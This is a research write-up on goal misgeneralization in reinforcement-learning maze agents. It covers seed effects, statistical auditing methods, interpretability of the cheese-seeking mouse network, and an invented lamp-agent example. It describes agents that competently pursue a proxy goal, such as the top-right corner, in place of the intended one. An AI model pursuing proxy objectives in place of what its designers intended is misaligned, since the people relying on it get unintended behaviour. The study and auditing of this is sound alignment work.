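*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) is the largest study of how much the seed alone can matter. It started from the maze agents that learned to reach a yellow line and then mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the program in that test shrank each image before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. They built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

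In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their seed, and each was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the other object was invisible, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counted as a full preference.

Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Sampling error can't explain such differences, since with 1,000 levels the standard error of each agent's preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. The same training procedure apparently produced some agents that followed colour and others that followed shape.

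Ramanauskas and Şimşek think colour explains most of this apparent preference for shape. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either grid, and training favours neither. In tests on a black background, agents divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their choices in that test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

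That leaves much unexplained, and one result goes against the theory. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the line. They expected no confusion between colour and shape, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

A search for unusual behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line found just one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An auditor who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of finding one like it.

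The study didn't divide the mazes into regions, so it doesn't show that maps of influence change with the seed. But if the seed can determine which feature an agent follows, it could plausibly also determine where the agent follows it. Similarly, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the seed substantially changed how image classifiers performed on corrupted images.

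Brown and Young argue that the many similar sequences of goals in their study partly make up for training only one agent on each. That is reasonable for an average over all the sequences, but a surprising result for a single sequence could be due to the random seed used in training.

### How many training runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Two or three seeds are not much better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow, as expected when the bootstrap can only recombine the same three values. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, recommends at least 100 runs for each algorithm in each environment, but this is for ranking many algorithms whose scores may be close. A difference as large as the one between the invented top and bottom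 bands should need fewer runs, provided that most agents show it.

Instead of averaging across agents, one can simply count those whose influence peaks in the top band. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for the probability that a new training run will reach a given stage of the task. When all 50 of a method's seeds reach it, the 95% interval is 92.9% to 100%. The same formula applies to the probability that a new agent's influence will peak in the top band. The interval is 72% to 100% if this is true of ten agents out of ten, and 21% to 100% if it is true of one out of one.

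An average can also hide a difference between two groups of agents. Suppose six of ten agents have a slope of 0.6 and the other four have a slope of 0. The mean is 0.36, with a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.58, but none of the agents has a slope in that range. Plotting one point per agent, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek do, would show the two groups.

### Correcting for a search

An auditor who can't choose a single partition in advance has to correct for having tried many. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 partitions each p-value has to be below 0.25% instead of 5%. A permutation test on the lamp maze's four bands can't produce a p-value that small. The test would need at least six regions, all with different training correlations, which would make the smallest possible p-value 1/720, or about 0.14%.

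When there are many tests, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of the auditor's reported findings that are false. This is less strict, and suits a first search for partitions worth testing again on new agents.

Both corrections need accurate p-values. Phipson and Smyth describe a search over 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations for each. If the researcher divides b by m without adding 1 to each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even when no gene has an effect. No correction can remove these false findings, because zero is below every threshold. Adding 1 to each makes the smallest possible p-value 1/1,001. *permApprox* (2026) points out that with few permutations, even the smallest possible p-value may be above a strict threshold.

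Partitions of the same states often overlap, so their results are correlated and Bonferroni can be too strict. The auditor can instead compare the original result with results from shuffled data. For a single agent, this means randomly reassigning the measured influences among the mazes, which breaks any connection with the goal's position. The auditor then searches all the partitions again and records the largest regional difference. After 999 shuffles, a real difference should be larger than nearly all of those recorded.

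Neuroscientists use the same approach to find where and when the brain responds to something, a problem much like an auditor's search for hot spots on a map of goal squares. In *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading*, the researchers looked for clusters of strong responses across electrodes and time. They randomly reversed the signs of the responses 1,000 times and accepted a cluster only if it was significantly larger, at the 5% level, than the clusters in the altered data.

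### Maps of influence and maps of failure

It is tempting to look for a shortcut in the regions where the agent fails. But a shortcut causes failures only when the spurious feature and the goal point in different directions. If f is the invented agent's failure rate in a band when the lamp is on the goal's side, p is the agreement rate and I is the lamp's influence, the overall failure rate in that band is

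f + (1 − p) × I.

When p is close to 1, the second term is small however large the influence is.

| Band (invented) | Influence | Failures in training conditions | Failures with the lamp on a random side | Failures with the lamp always opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.60 | 5% | 32% | 62% |
| Upper middle | 0.20 | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| Lower middle | 0.04 | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Bottom | 0.03 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 15% |

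In training conditions, the agent fails less often in bands where the lamp influences it more, so the top band has the most influence and the fewest failures. A policy that ignored the goal and always followed the lamp would also fail in 5% of top-band episodes, so the failure rate there can't distinguish complete dependence from partial dependence. Once the lamp's side is random, the top band has the most failures, although the policy and its influence map haven't changed.

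Suau and colleagues trained agents in the Frozen T-Maze that failed only after ice pushed them off their usual routes. A failure map would mark the states after the ice, but the agents may have depended on their location, rather than on the coloured signal, just as much before they reached the ice.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal account of where failures can occur. They compare the true goal R with a proxy goal R̃, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. A level θ is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

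argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ),

where V is the expected return of policy π. The level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy does worse than the optimum on the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Training on a non-distinguishing level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly, and testing on one never reveals it.

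A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent is incompetent. To check this, the researchers tested their agents on non-distinguishing levels, where the maze agents did well. They also rescored the distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the real goal. Agents that scored badly on the true goal tended to score well on the proxy, so they were competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

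The researchers also mapped the agents' returns by the position of the cheese, using 122 levels that differed only in that position. With standard training, agents kept heading for the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. As that share rose, or when training used methods that select levels where the agent does badly, the maps showed good returns over more of the maze. Some maps still had blind spots, isolated cheese positions where the agent did poorly.

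These maps mark where the agent fails, so a good return with the cheese in the corner doesn't show whether the agent was following the cheese. Each map also comes from one agent, the first of eight seeds, in one wall layout, so a blind spot might be specific to that agent or maze rather than typical of the training method.

An auditor could make both kinds of map in another of their environments, where the proxy is a dish that usually sits under the cheese in training. The observation includes the dish's position six times to encourage agents to rely on it. By repeating a feature swap on the dish for each cheese position, the auditor could measure the dish's influence even where the agent had never failed in training.

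## Maze agents whose behaviour changes with the goal's position

One agent in Langosco and colleagues' 2022 paper was a simulated mouse trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In testing it could be anywhere, and the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied which mazes led one of these trained agents to each behaviour.

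### Training and testing

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks. For network n, the cheese was on a random free square among the top-right n × n squares during training. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5, which has 3.5 million parameters and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training, the mouse reached it nearly every time.

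The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and sees the whole maze from above. The largest mazes measure 25 by 25 squares, and smaller ones have padding around them. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

In training, the corner was a good but imperfect guide to the cheese. The cheese could be on any free square of the 5×5 area, so a mouse that always walked straight to the corner square would sometimes have missed it. However, two members of the group, Peli and Alex, pointed out in an April 2023 blog post that the paths to the cheese and to the corner almost never diverged before the mouse entered that area. Training therefore penalised heading for the corner only near the end of the route.

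The decision square is the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. A mouse heading for the corner then walks onto the cheese and the episode ends, so its success doesn't show which of the two it was heading for. If there is a decision square, the mouse has to take one path or the other, and its choice is evidence of its target.

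### What predicts the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the agent once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square. To test behaviour outside the training conditions, they also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 area. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

They then tried to improve on this with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of success as a weighted sum of variables:

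ln[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, and a negative weight means success is less likely when that variable is larger. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest.

The researchers tried 11 variables, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner. They measured each distance in a straight line and in steps through the maze. Six of the variables predicted better than the 71.4% baseline on their own, each with a negative weight. Three of the six still had negative weights when combined with the others.

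| Distance | Accuracy using this distance alone | Weight in the three-variable model | Accuracy of that model without this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The three distances together gave an accuracy of 82.4%, with over a third fewer errors than the baseline. The cheese's distance from the corner contributed most. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact weights and put more trust in their signs. The distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, was no better than the baseline.

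In the March 2023 blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues), the mouse makes a four-square detour to fetch cheese close to the corner in one maze, but doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another. The post was the group's first write-up, and their later paper has the same title.

Maze size might explain part of the pattern, because all the distances tend to be short in a small maze and none of the 11 variables measures size. But if size were the main cause, the distance from the decision square to the corner should also have predicted success.

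### The objection about correlated predictors

The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two predictors are this strongly correlated, it is hard to determine from a regression which one matters, and either weight may have the wrong sign. Dan Braun, a reader of the March post, raised this objection and advised the group to check how stable the weights were.

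That post had reported a fourth variable, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner. Its weight was positive, so the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was farther away. When the variable was used alone, its weight was negative. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain the positive sign and suspected that their statistical model was too simple.

In reply, Peli and Alex calculated variance inflation factors, which measure how much overlap between predictors increases the uncertainty of each weight. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. In the three-variable model, the factor was 1.05 for the cheese's distance from the corner and about 4.65 for each of the two distances from the decision square. The objection is therefore serious for the decision-square distances but hardly affects the corner distance in that model.

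They also refitted the six-variable model on 2,000 random splits of the data, and the same three variables kept their signs. A further test used 200 random subsets of the variables. Peli and Alex report that the corner distance changed sign a few times in this test, but Mini and colleagues write that none of the three variables ever did. Mini and colleagues also give the six-variable weight for the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese as +0.523, while it is −0.523 in the April post. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since they count that variable among those with a stable sign.

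Experiments with edited mazes are better evidence that a distance causes the mouse's choice than regression coefficients are, since a coefficient can keep the same sign without the distance being a cause. When Peli and Alex moved walls to add steps between the decision square and the cheese, without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move rather than success, because a longer path also gives the mouse more chances to stray. The regressions used success, so straying may explain some of the effect they found for steps.

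The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has the weakest support. It is hard to change on its own, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the model predicted just as well without it. Peli and Alex call their evidence for it weak and describe their whole procedure as non-rigorous.

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-variable regression on Langosco and colleagues' networks for n = 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. They left out the networks with n = 1 and n = 2, which didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 area. The weights for steps to the cheese and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13 networks. The weight for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

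### Maps by square

Mini and colleagues also mapped how readily the mouse goes to each square. For a direct path of t steps from the start to a square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

P_path = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t).

Taking the t-th root makes short and long paths comparable, but the result is much higher than the chance of walking the whole path without a wrong move. If the mouse had a 0.9 probability of taking each step correctly, P_path would be 0.9, but it would complete a ten-step path without error only 35% of the time.

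They made one map without any cheese and another by placing cheese on each square in turn. Without cheese, the values were highest near the route from the bottom-left to the top-right corner, so a high value in the map with cheese may mean only that the square lies on a route the mouse would take anyway. The difference between the two maps is more useful because it shows how much the cheese itself attracts the mouse to each square.

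The failure maps by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the effect isn't specific to Langosco and colleagues' program or to the top-right corner. Abdel Sadek's group trained agents in a newly written 13-by-13 maze with randomly scattered walls and a random starting square. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and the agents learned to seek that corner.

### Channels that track the cheese

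About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels while moving the cheese and found 11 with high values at the cheese's location.

To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a different maze and ran the rest of the network. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was elsewhere. This suggests that the channels mainly carry the cheese's location but also carry something else.

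The effect was much smaller when averaged over all free squares, most of which leave the mouse little choice. In 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26 percentage points when the cheese was elsewhere, compared with 0.88 when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percentage points.

The replacement also shows that the cheese's position matters when the walls stay the same. In the group's examples, when the substituted values came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to the cheese's location in that maze. When the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

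Mini and colleagues could also often send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze by raising the single matching value in channel 55 to 5.5. This worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average P_path was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the target worked better still, so the network must also have other ways of tracking the cheese.

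Another edit made the mouse less attracted to the cheese. The researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference at every later step. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding the difference had no effect. They made a similar edit for the corner by comparing a maze with an altered version whose top-right reachable square was higher up. Adding that difference drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the corner's attraction. Either result might mislead a researcher who tried only adding or only subtracting.

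### Channel 121

In July 2023, another researcher looked for the point at which the same network confuses the way to the cheese with the way to the corner. The researcher started with two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The values of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the move, added up to 36.7 when the path led up and 1.9 when it led right.

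The researcher then compared 1,000 mazes that had the cheese inside the 5×5 training area with 1,000 that had it outside. Every maze was 25 by 25 squares, with the mouse on the decision square and a total above 30 in channel 121. When the cheese was inside the training area, the path to it almost always led up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was outside, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, although the path to the cheese usually led in another direction.

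Channel 73 played the same role for moves to the right. When its signal was strong and the cheese was in the training area, the cheese lay to the right in 98% of cases. When the cheese was outside that area, this fell to 33%, and in nearly all the other cases the path to the corner led right. Both channels predicted the cheese's direction less reliably the farther the cheese was from the corner.

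The researcher acknowledged that this comparison did not control for distance. Decision squares are closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training area, so the channels might simply be more reliable at short range, wherever the cheese is.

To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse's moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the unedited network. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but not that it represents the top-right corner. The mouse seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any upward tendency would help. Setting 16 important channels to zero in another maze didn't stop the mouse from reaching the cheese, which suggests that the network spreads this information over many channels.

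### Changing the size of the goal area

Langosco and colleagues found in 2022 that agents generalised better when the cheese could appear in a larger area. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) repeated the experiment with areas up to 10 × 10 and shorter training of 75 million steps. Agents trained with the ordinary reward again did better on randomly placed cheese as the area grew. Every agent earned the maximum reward in training, so the differences in testing could not be predicted from training scores.

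They also tried to correct the agents without changing the training mazes. Two thirds of the way through training, they recorded the agent's routes in mazes with cheese anywhere and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, to choose the better of two routes in each of 1,800 pairs. A second network learned to predict these preferences, and its predictions served as the reward for the rest of training. This improved the test results for seven of the ten area sizes, most of all for 4 × 4. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the corner square.

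Placing the cheese in a larger area during training makes the corner a poorer guide to its location and gives the agent practice in reaching it in more places. The test results are averages over the whole maze, so they don't show whether the agent improved only in the newly added part of that area or in the rest of the maze too.

Placing the cheese within a larger area during training doesn't completely stop the agent from heading for the top-right corner. In the comments on Peli and Alex's post, a reader predicted that a slight change in training would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese. Alex replied that even the n = 15 network sometimes heads for the top right, although this area covered the whole maze in many of its training mazes. He also said that a member of the group had retrained networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. The reader also suggested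 letting the cheese appear in either of two corners, which would be a better test because it breaks the link between the cheese and the top right while keeping the total area small.

### Later studies of maze agents

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested one of Langosco and colleagues' networks on hand-drawn mazes. In a maze with no cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability above 80%. This could have been a simple preference for going up, so they drew another maze in which a step left apparently brought the mouse closer to the corner. There, it went left with a probability of 96%.

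They also tested whether the mouse treats the corner as a first stop on the way to the cheese. If so, it should turn towards the cheese from there. When they started it in the corner, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and took the direct route to the cheese less than 10% of the time. Each of these tests used a single maze, so the results are useful examples but don't establish how often the mouse behaves this way.

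Brown and Young's 2026 study averages its object scores over the objects' positions, so an agent could still prefer one object in one part of the maze and the other elsewhere. Sorting the same episodes by object position would test this. Neither this study nor the one by Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeats the decision-square regressions on new agents.

### One shortcut or several tendencies

The simplest explanation of the mouse's behaviour is that it has learned both to seek the cheese and to seek the corner, and that the two compete. Suppose it gives the cheese and the corner fixed values, V_cheese and V_corner, and discounts each by a factor γ, below 1, for every step. If the cheese is m steps from the decision square and the corner is k steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when

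V_cheese γᵐ > V_corner γᵏ,

which is the same as

m − k < ln(V_cheese / V_corner) / ln(1/γ).

The model does not use straight-line distances. It also predicts how the length of the path between the cheese and the corner affects the mouse's choice. Because the maze has no loops, this path passes through the decision square, so its length is m + k, where m is the distance from that square to the cheese and k is the distance from it to the corner. If m stays the same, a longer path means that the corner is farther from the decision square, so the mouse should be more likely to choose the cheese.

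The regressions partly agree with this prediction. When Peli and Alex added the number of steps between the cheese and the corner to their three variables, its weight was +1.099. They distrusted this result because the weight is negative when this is the only variable, and because they saw no intuitive mechanism for a positive one. But simple discounting predicts a positive weight, both here and for the distance from the decision square to the corner, where a positive weight puzzled Turner and colleagues. These predictors overlap heavily, so discounting is only a possible explanation, but the positive signs may not be artefacts.

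The model can't explain the strongest result, that the mouse is less likely to choose the cheese when the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner is large. Peli and Alex suggest a more complicated model in which the mouse gains value on every step from being near the corner, and extra value from reaching the cheese. The mouse would then lose little value by going to cheese near the corner. They doubt that this model would predict the mouse's choices well, but think it is worth testing.

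The researchers favour the explanation that the network has learned several tendencies, each of which is stronger the more the situation resembles those that led to reward in training. In training, the mouse turned towards the cheese when the cheese was close by and near the corner, so it still does this most readily under those conditions. This explanation fits the regressions well. It is also very flexible, because the researchers can add another tendency whenever a new variable turns out to matter.

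Some behaviour fits neither a cheese goal nor a corner goal. The mouse often stops short of the corner, and in some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues had expected to find exactly these two goals and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than a combination of the two.

The mouse's choice at a decision square depends on how strongly the cheese attracts it compared with the corner. If the mouse ignores cheese in the bottom right, the cheese may attract it less there, or the corner may attract it more. Comparing the same decision square with and without cheese would help to distinguish these explanations. If the mouse turns towards the corner with about the same probability in every region when there is no cheese, most of the regional difference must come from the cheese's attraction.

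The results are consistent with either a corner shortcut that varies in strength or a cheese-seeking tendency that weakens away from the training area. They rule out a mouse that always heads for the corner and one that weighs two fixed goals by path length alone.

### How much of the regional method these studies cover

| Work | How it divides the mazes | What it changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
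| Regressions by Mini and colleagues and Peli and Alex | By distances between cheese, decision square and corner | Nothing | Whether the mouse reaches the cheese |
| Maps by Mini and colleagues | By target square | Presence of cheese, or values inside the network | Move probabilities along the direct path |
| Channel 121 analysis | Cheese inside or outside the training area | Channel 121 set to zero, in a separate test | The channel's signal, the mouse's move and its success |
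| Nait El Barj and Sautory | No division | Size of the goal area in training, and the reward | Average reward |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | By cheese square | Share of training mazes with cheese elsewhere, and the training method | Return |

Most of these studies do the first step, dividing the mazes by the goal's position or by a distance that depends on it. The maps with and without cheese come closest to measuring influence by region, but they measure the influence of the cheese, which is the intended feature. They also show the effect of adding cheese to an empty maze instead of moving it.

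None of the studies compares influence with training correlations region by region. The mouse with n = 5 never encountered cheese outside the top-right area in training, so this comparison would be impossible in the rest of the maze. The networks with larger goal areas would allow it in more of the maze, but the researchers pooled all cheese positions in their regressions for each network.

The most important missing test would swap one separate spurious feature in every region, which isn't possible when the cue is a corner of the maze. The altered maze with a higher top-right square approximates this test, but it also changes the walls and therefore the available paths.

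Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze with a dish under the cheese does contain a separate feature, the dish. With standard training, agents learned to seek the cheese when as few as 1% of training mazes separated it from the dish, a much smaller share than was needed in the corner maze. But the dish was with the cheese equally often in every part of the maze. To carry out the full method, researchers could train agents with the dish under the cheese in, say, 95% of mazes when the cheese is in the top rows and much less often when it is lower down. They could then apply the dish swap in each region, at the square where the paths to the dish and the cheese split.

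## Whether concentration shows a learned shortcut

For the invented lamp agent, unlike the cheese-seeking mouse, the auditor has both a map of influence and a map of training correlations. The two maps match, and the inference that the agent learned a shortcut is based on this match.

1. The lamp influences the agent more in some bands than in others.
2. Those are the bands in which the training correlation was strongest.
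3. Nothing else about those bands explains the difference.
4. Training on the correlation therefore produced the dependence on the lamp.

The auditor can establish the first two claims by measurement if the measure of influence doesn't itself draw on the training correlation, which rules out conditional Shapley values. The third claim is much harder to establish because it covers every difference between the bands, including those nobody has thought to measure.

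### Other explanations for the peak

The top band had twice as many training episodes as any other. The extra experience might make the agent respond more strongly to everything it sees there, including the lamp. It could also weaken the lamp's influence, because more episodes normally include more cases in which following the lamp fails. The other three bands had equal numbers of episodes, so experience can't explain why the lamp's influence is 0.20 in the upper middle band and 0.04 in the lower middle one. It might still explain part of the gap between 0.20 and the top band's 0.60. If the designers saved copies of the agent during training, the auditor can test the copy from the halfway point, when the agent had trained on as many top-band episodes as it would in each other band by the end. If that copy already shows the peak, the extra experience wasn't necessary to produce it.

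Low confidence could also produce a peak, since almost any edit will change the choice of an agent that is close to indifferent. In the top band, the invented agent goes to the goal with a probability of 0.98 when the lamp is on the goal's side, but part of that confidence may come from the lamp. A fairer measure averages the log-odds with the lamp on the goal's side and on the opposite side. As probabilities, these averages are 0.85, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.87 from the top band to the bottom. The agent's underlying confidence is therefore nearly the same in every band, so the same shift in log-odds from the lamp would have changed its choices by similar amounts. The auditor can also move the potted plant in each band separately. If the plant too has much more influence in the top band than elsewhere, the agent is probably sensitive to any change there.

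The goal is always visible in the invented maze. If a wall hid it in some states, the lamp would be informative there, and this could explain the auditor's measurement. Suppose the goal were hidden in 60% of top-band states, and the agent followed the lamp in those states and ignored it in the rest. The lamp's influence would be 1 where the goal was hidden and 0 where it was visible, averaging the same 0.60 that the auditor measured. Measuring the two kinds of state separately would reveal this. The agent would still have learned to depend on the lamp from the correlation, but the remedy would be to let it see the goal.

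The same feature can be spurious in one region and necessary in another. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a medical system that has learned to recommend urgent care for arm pain, because arm pain often accompanies heart attacks. The system should ignore arm pain once it knows that the patient has had a heart attack, but it needs to consider arm pain when treating a patient with an injured arm. A peak in the influence of arm pain among patients with arm injuries would reflect correct behaviour.

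A network may also respond to a feature that never predicted anything. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses guided agents' later choices most strongly and black most weakly, and training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the agents' preference for another. A lamp might attract an agent in a similar way, perhaps more strongly when the goal is far from the junction. Training a control agent for which the lamp is useless would test this.

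In the tool-using language models, comparison with a control can change the conclusion considerably. When Yang and colleagues put the tag "CODE" on every maths question in training, the tag raised needless Python use by 3.8 percentage points on 2Wiki, a set of factual questions held out of training. But it also raised Python use by 2.4 points in a control model trained without tags, so the correlation in training can account for only 1.4 points. In another case, the comparison made the effect larger. A tag resembling the header of a programming notebook, which had accompanied factual questions in training, raised searches on DeepMath by 3.5 points but lowered them by 2.2 points in the control model, a difference of 5.7 points. The researchers consider the 3.5-point rise to be within normal variation, and with one training run per condition, both differences from the control could be noise.

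Unfamiliar edits are the hardest explanation to exclude, because the edits are most unfamiliar where the correlation is strongest. An agent that behaved erratically in rare situations would therefore have a map of influence much like that of an agent with a shortcut. However, confusion alone would not push the probability below 0.50, so at least 0.12 of the fall in the top band, from 0.50 to 0.38, must come from following the lamp. In the upper middle band the probability stays above 0.50, so this argument does not apply, but the lamp was opposite the goal in 30% of training episodes there, so the edits were hardly unfamiliar.

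Running the agent on unedited states from the training log rules out editing faults, but those states are still rare. To estimate the effect of rarity, the auditor can make an equally unusual edit that favours neither side, such as placing the lamp in the middle of the junction. If the agent still goes to the goal nearly every time, rarity by itself has little effect.

### Regions where the feature has a decision to change

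A feature's influence can be concentrated in some regions even if the training correlation is the same everywhere, because the feature may be irrelevant to the choice of action in other regions. Gajcin and Dusparic built an agent like this, which drives a taxi on a five-by-five grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off. They added a passenger descriptor that was highly correlated with the destination, and randomised the destination feature during training so that the agent had to rely on the descriptor instead.

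The ReCCoVER method selects states in which the agent's expected future reward is higher than in any state it could move to next. In each one, it changes a feature and runs the agent for a few steps. From the same starting point, it also runs other agents that were trained on different subsets of the features. It flags the state if the original agent does much worse than one of the others.

The method selected 16 states and tested an average of 8.81 altered environments in each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, and in all four the taxi was about to drop off the passenger. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet. The descriptor predicted the destination just as well before the pick-up as after it, because both stay fixed during an episode. The concentration therefore came from the structure of the task. An auditor can check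 for this by measuring how often the intended feature changes the correct action in each region. In the lamp maze, the correct turn at the junction always depends on the goal's side.

The four flagged states don't include every state where the agent depends on the destination. The agent needs the destination throughout the drive after the pick-up, but the method tested only states where expected reward was at a peak. It also measured reward over three steps instead of action probabilities, so it would miss any influence that didn't affect reward within those steps.

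Comparing several agents guards against one kind of bad edit. If moving a goal puts it out of reach, every agent will fail, so a success by any of them shows that the altered task is possible. But an agent may still fail only because an unusual state confuses it, and ReCCoVER deliberately looks for such states. It scores novelty as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state. These experiments required a score above 0.9, so only states visited once or never qualified. An agent trained without the descriptor may do well in such a state because the state looks familiar without that feature.

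The researchers also built a traffic environment in which the agent drives behind another vehicle. They randomised the traffic light's colour during training, so the agent learned to copy the vehicle ahead. ReCCoVER flagged the state in which the light was red and the other vehicle drove on. The agent can't always ignore that vehicle, because in other states it needs to know the vehicle's movements to avoid a collision. An auditor should therefore compare the vehicle's influence in each region with what the task requires there, instead of expecting no influence anywhere.

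### A shortcut without concentration

An agent can also have a shortcut without its influence being concentrated. Suppose an agent goes to the lamp in every band and ignores the goal. The lamp's influence is then 1 in all four bands, so the top band has a quarter of the total and the slope of influence on training correlation is zero. Neither measure shows concentration, although this agent depends on the lamp far more than the original agent does.

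Such an agent succeeds in only 72% of training episodes, so a designer would probably notice it. A weaker version would be harder to spot. If it goes to the goal with a probability of 0.95 when the lamp is on the same side and 0.65 when the lamp is opposite, it succeeds in about 87% of training episodes, compared with about 91% for the original agent. The lamp's influence on this weaker version is 0.30 in every band, including the two where the lamp never helped.

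A network could easily learn a rule like this, because it uses the same weights in every band and needs nothing extra to apply the rule everywhere. In Yang and colleagues' work, a dependence on search-related cues spread from factual questions, where the model learned it, to maths problems. The web-index tag had a larger effect on GSM8K, a set of maths problems the model had never trained on, than on the factual questions. If the model already searched for nearly every factual question, the tag could hardly have raised the search rate there, and a map would show its influence almost entirely outside the region where the model had learned it.

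A lack of concentration is therefore not evidence that an agent has no shortcut. A uniform dependence shows up in the average influence, which the auditor can compare with that of a control agent.

### Retraining with the correlation removed or moved

For comparison, the auditor trains new agents from scratch with the same network, algorithm, mazes and share of episodes in each band. The only change is how often the lamp stands on the goal's side. For the control agent, the rate is 50% in every band. For the moved-correlation agent, the rates are 50%, 50%, 70% and 95% from top to bottom, the reverse of the original order. The table's influences for these two agents are invented. They represent averages over several training runs, because the seed alone can change which feature an agent follows.

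| Band (invented) | Original agent | Control agent | Original minus control | Moved-correlation agent | Moved minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Upper middle | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Lower middle | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Bottom | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

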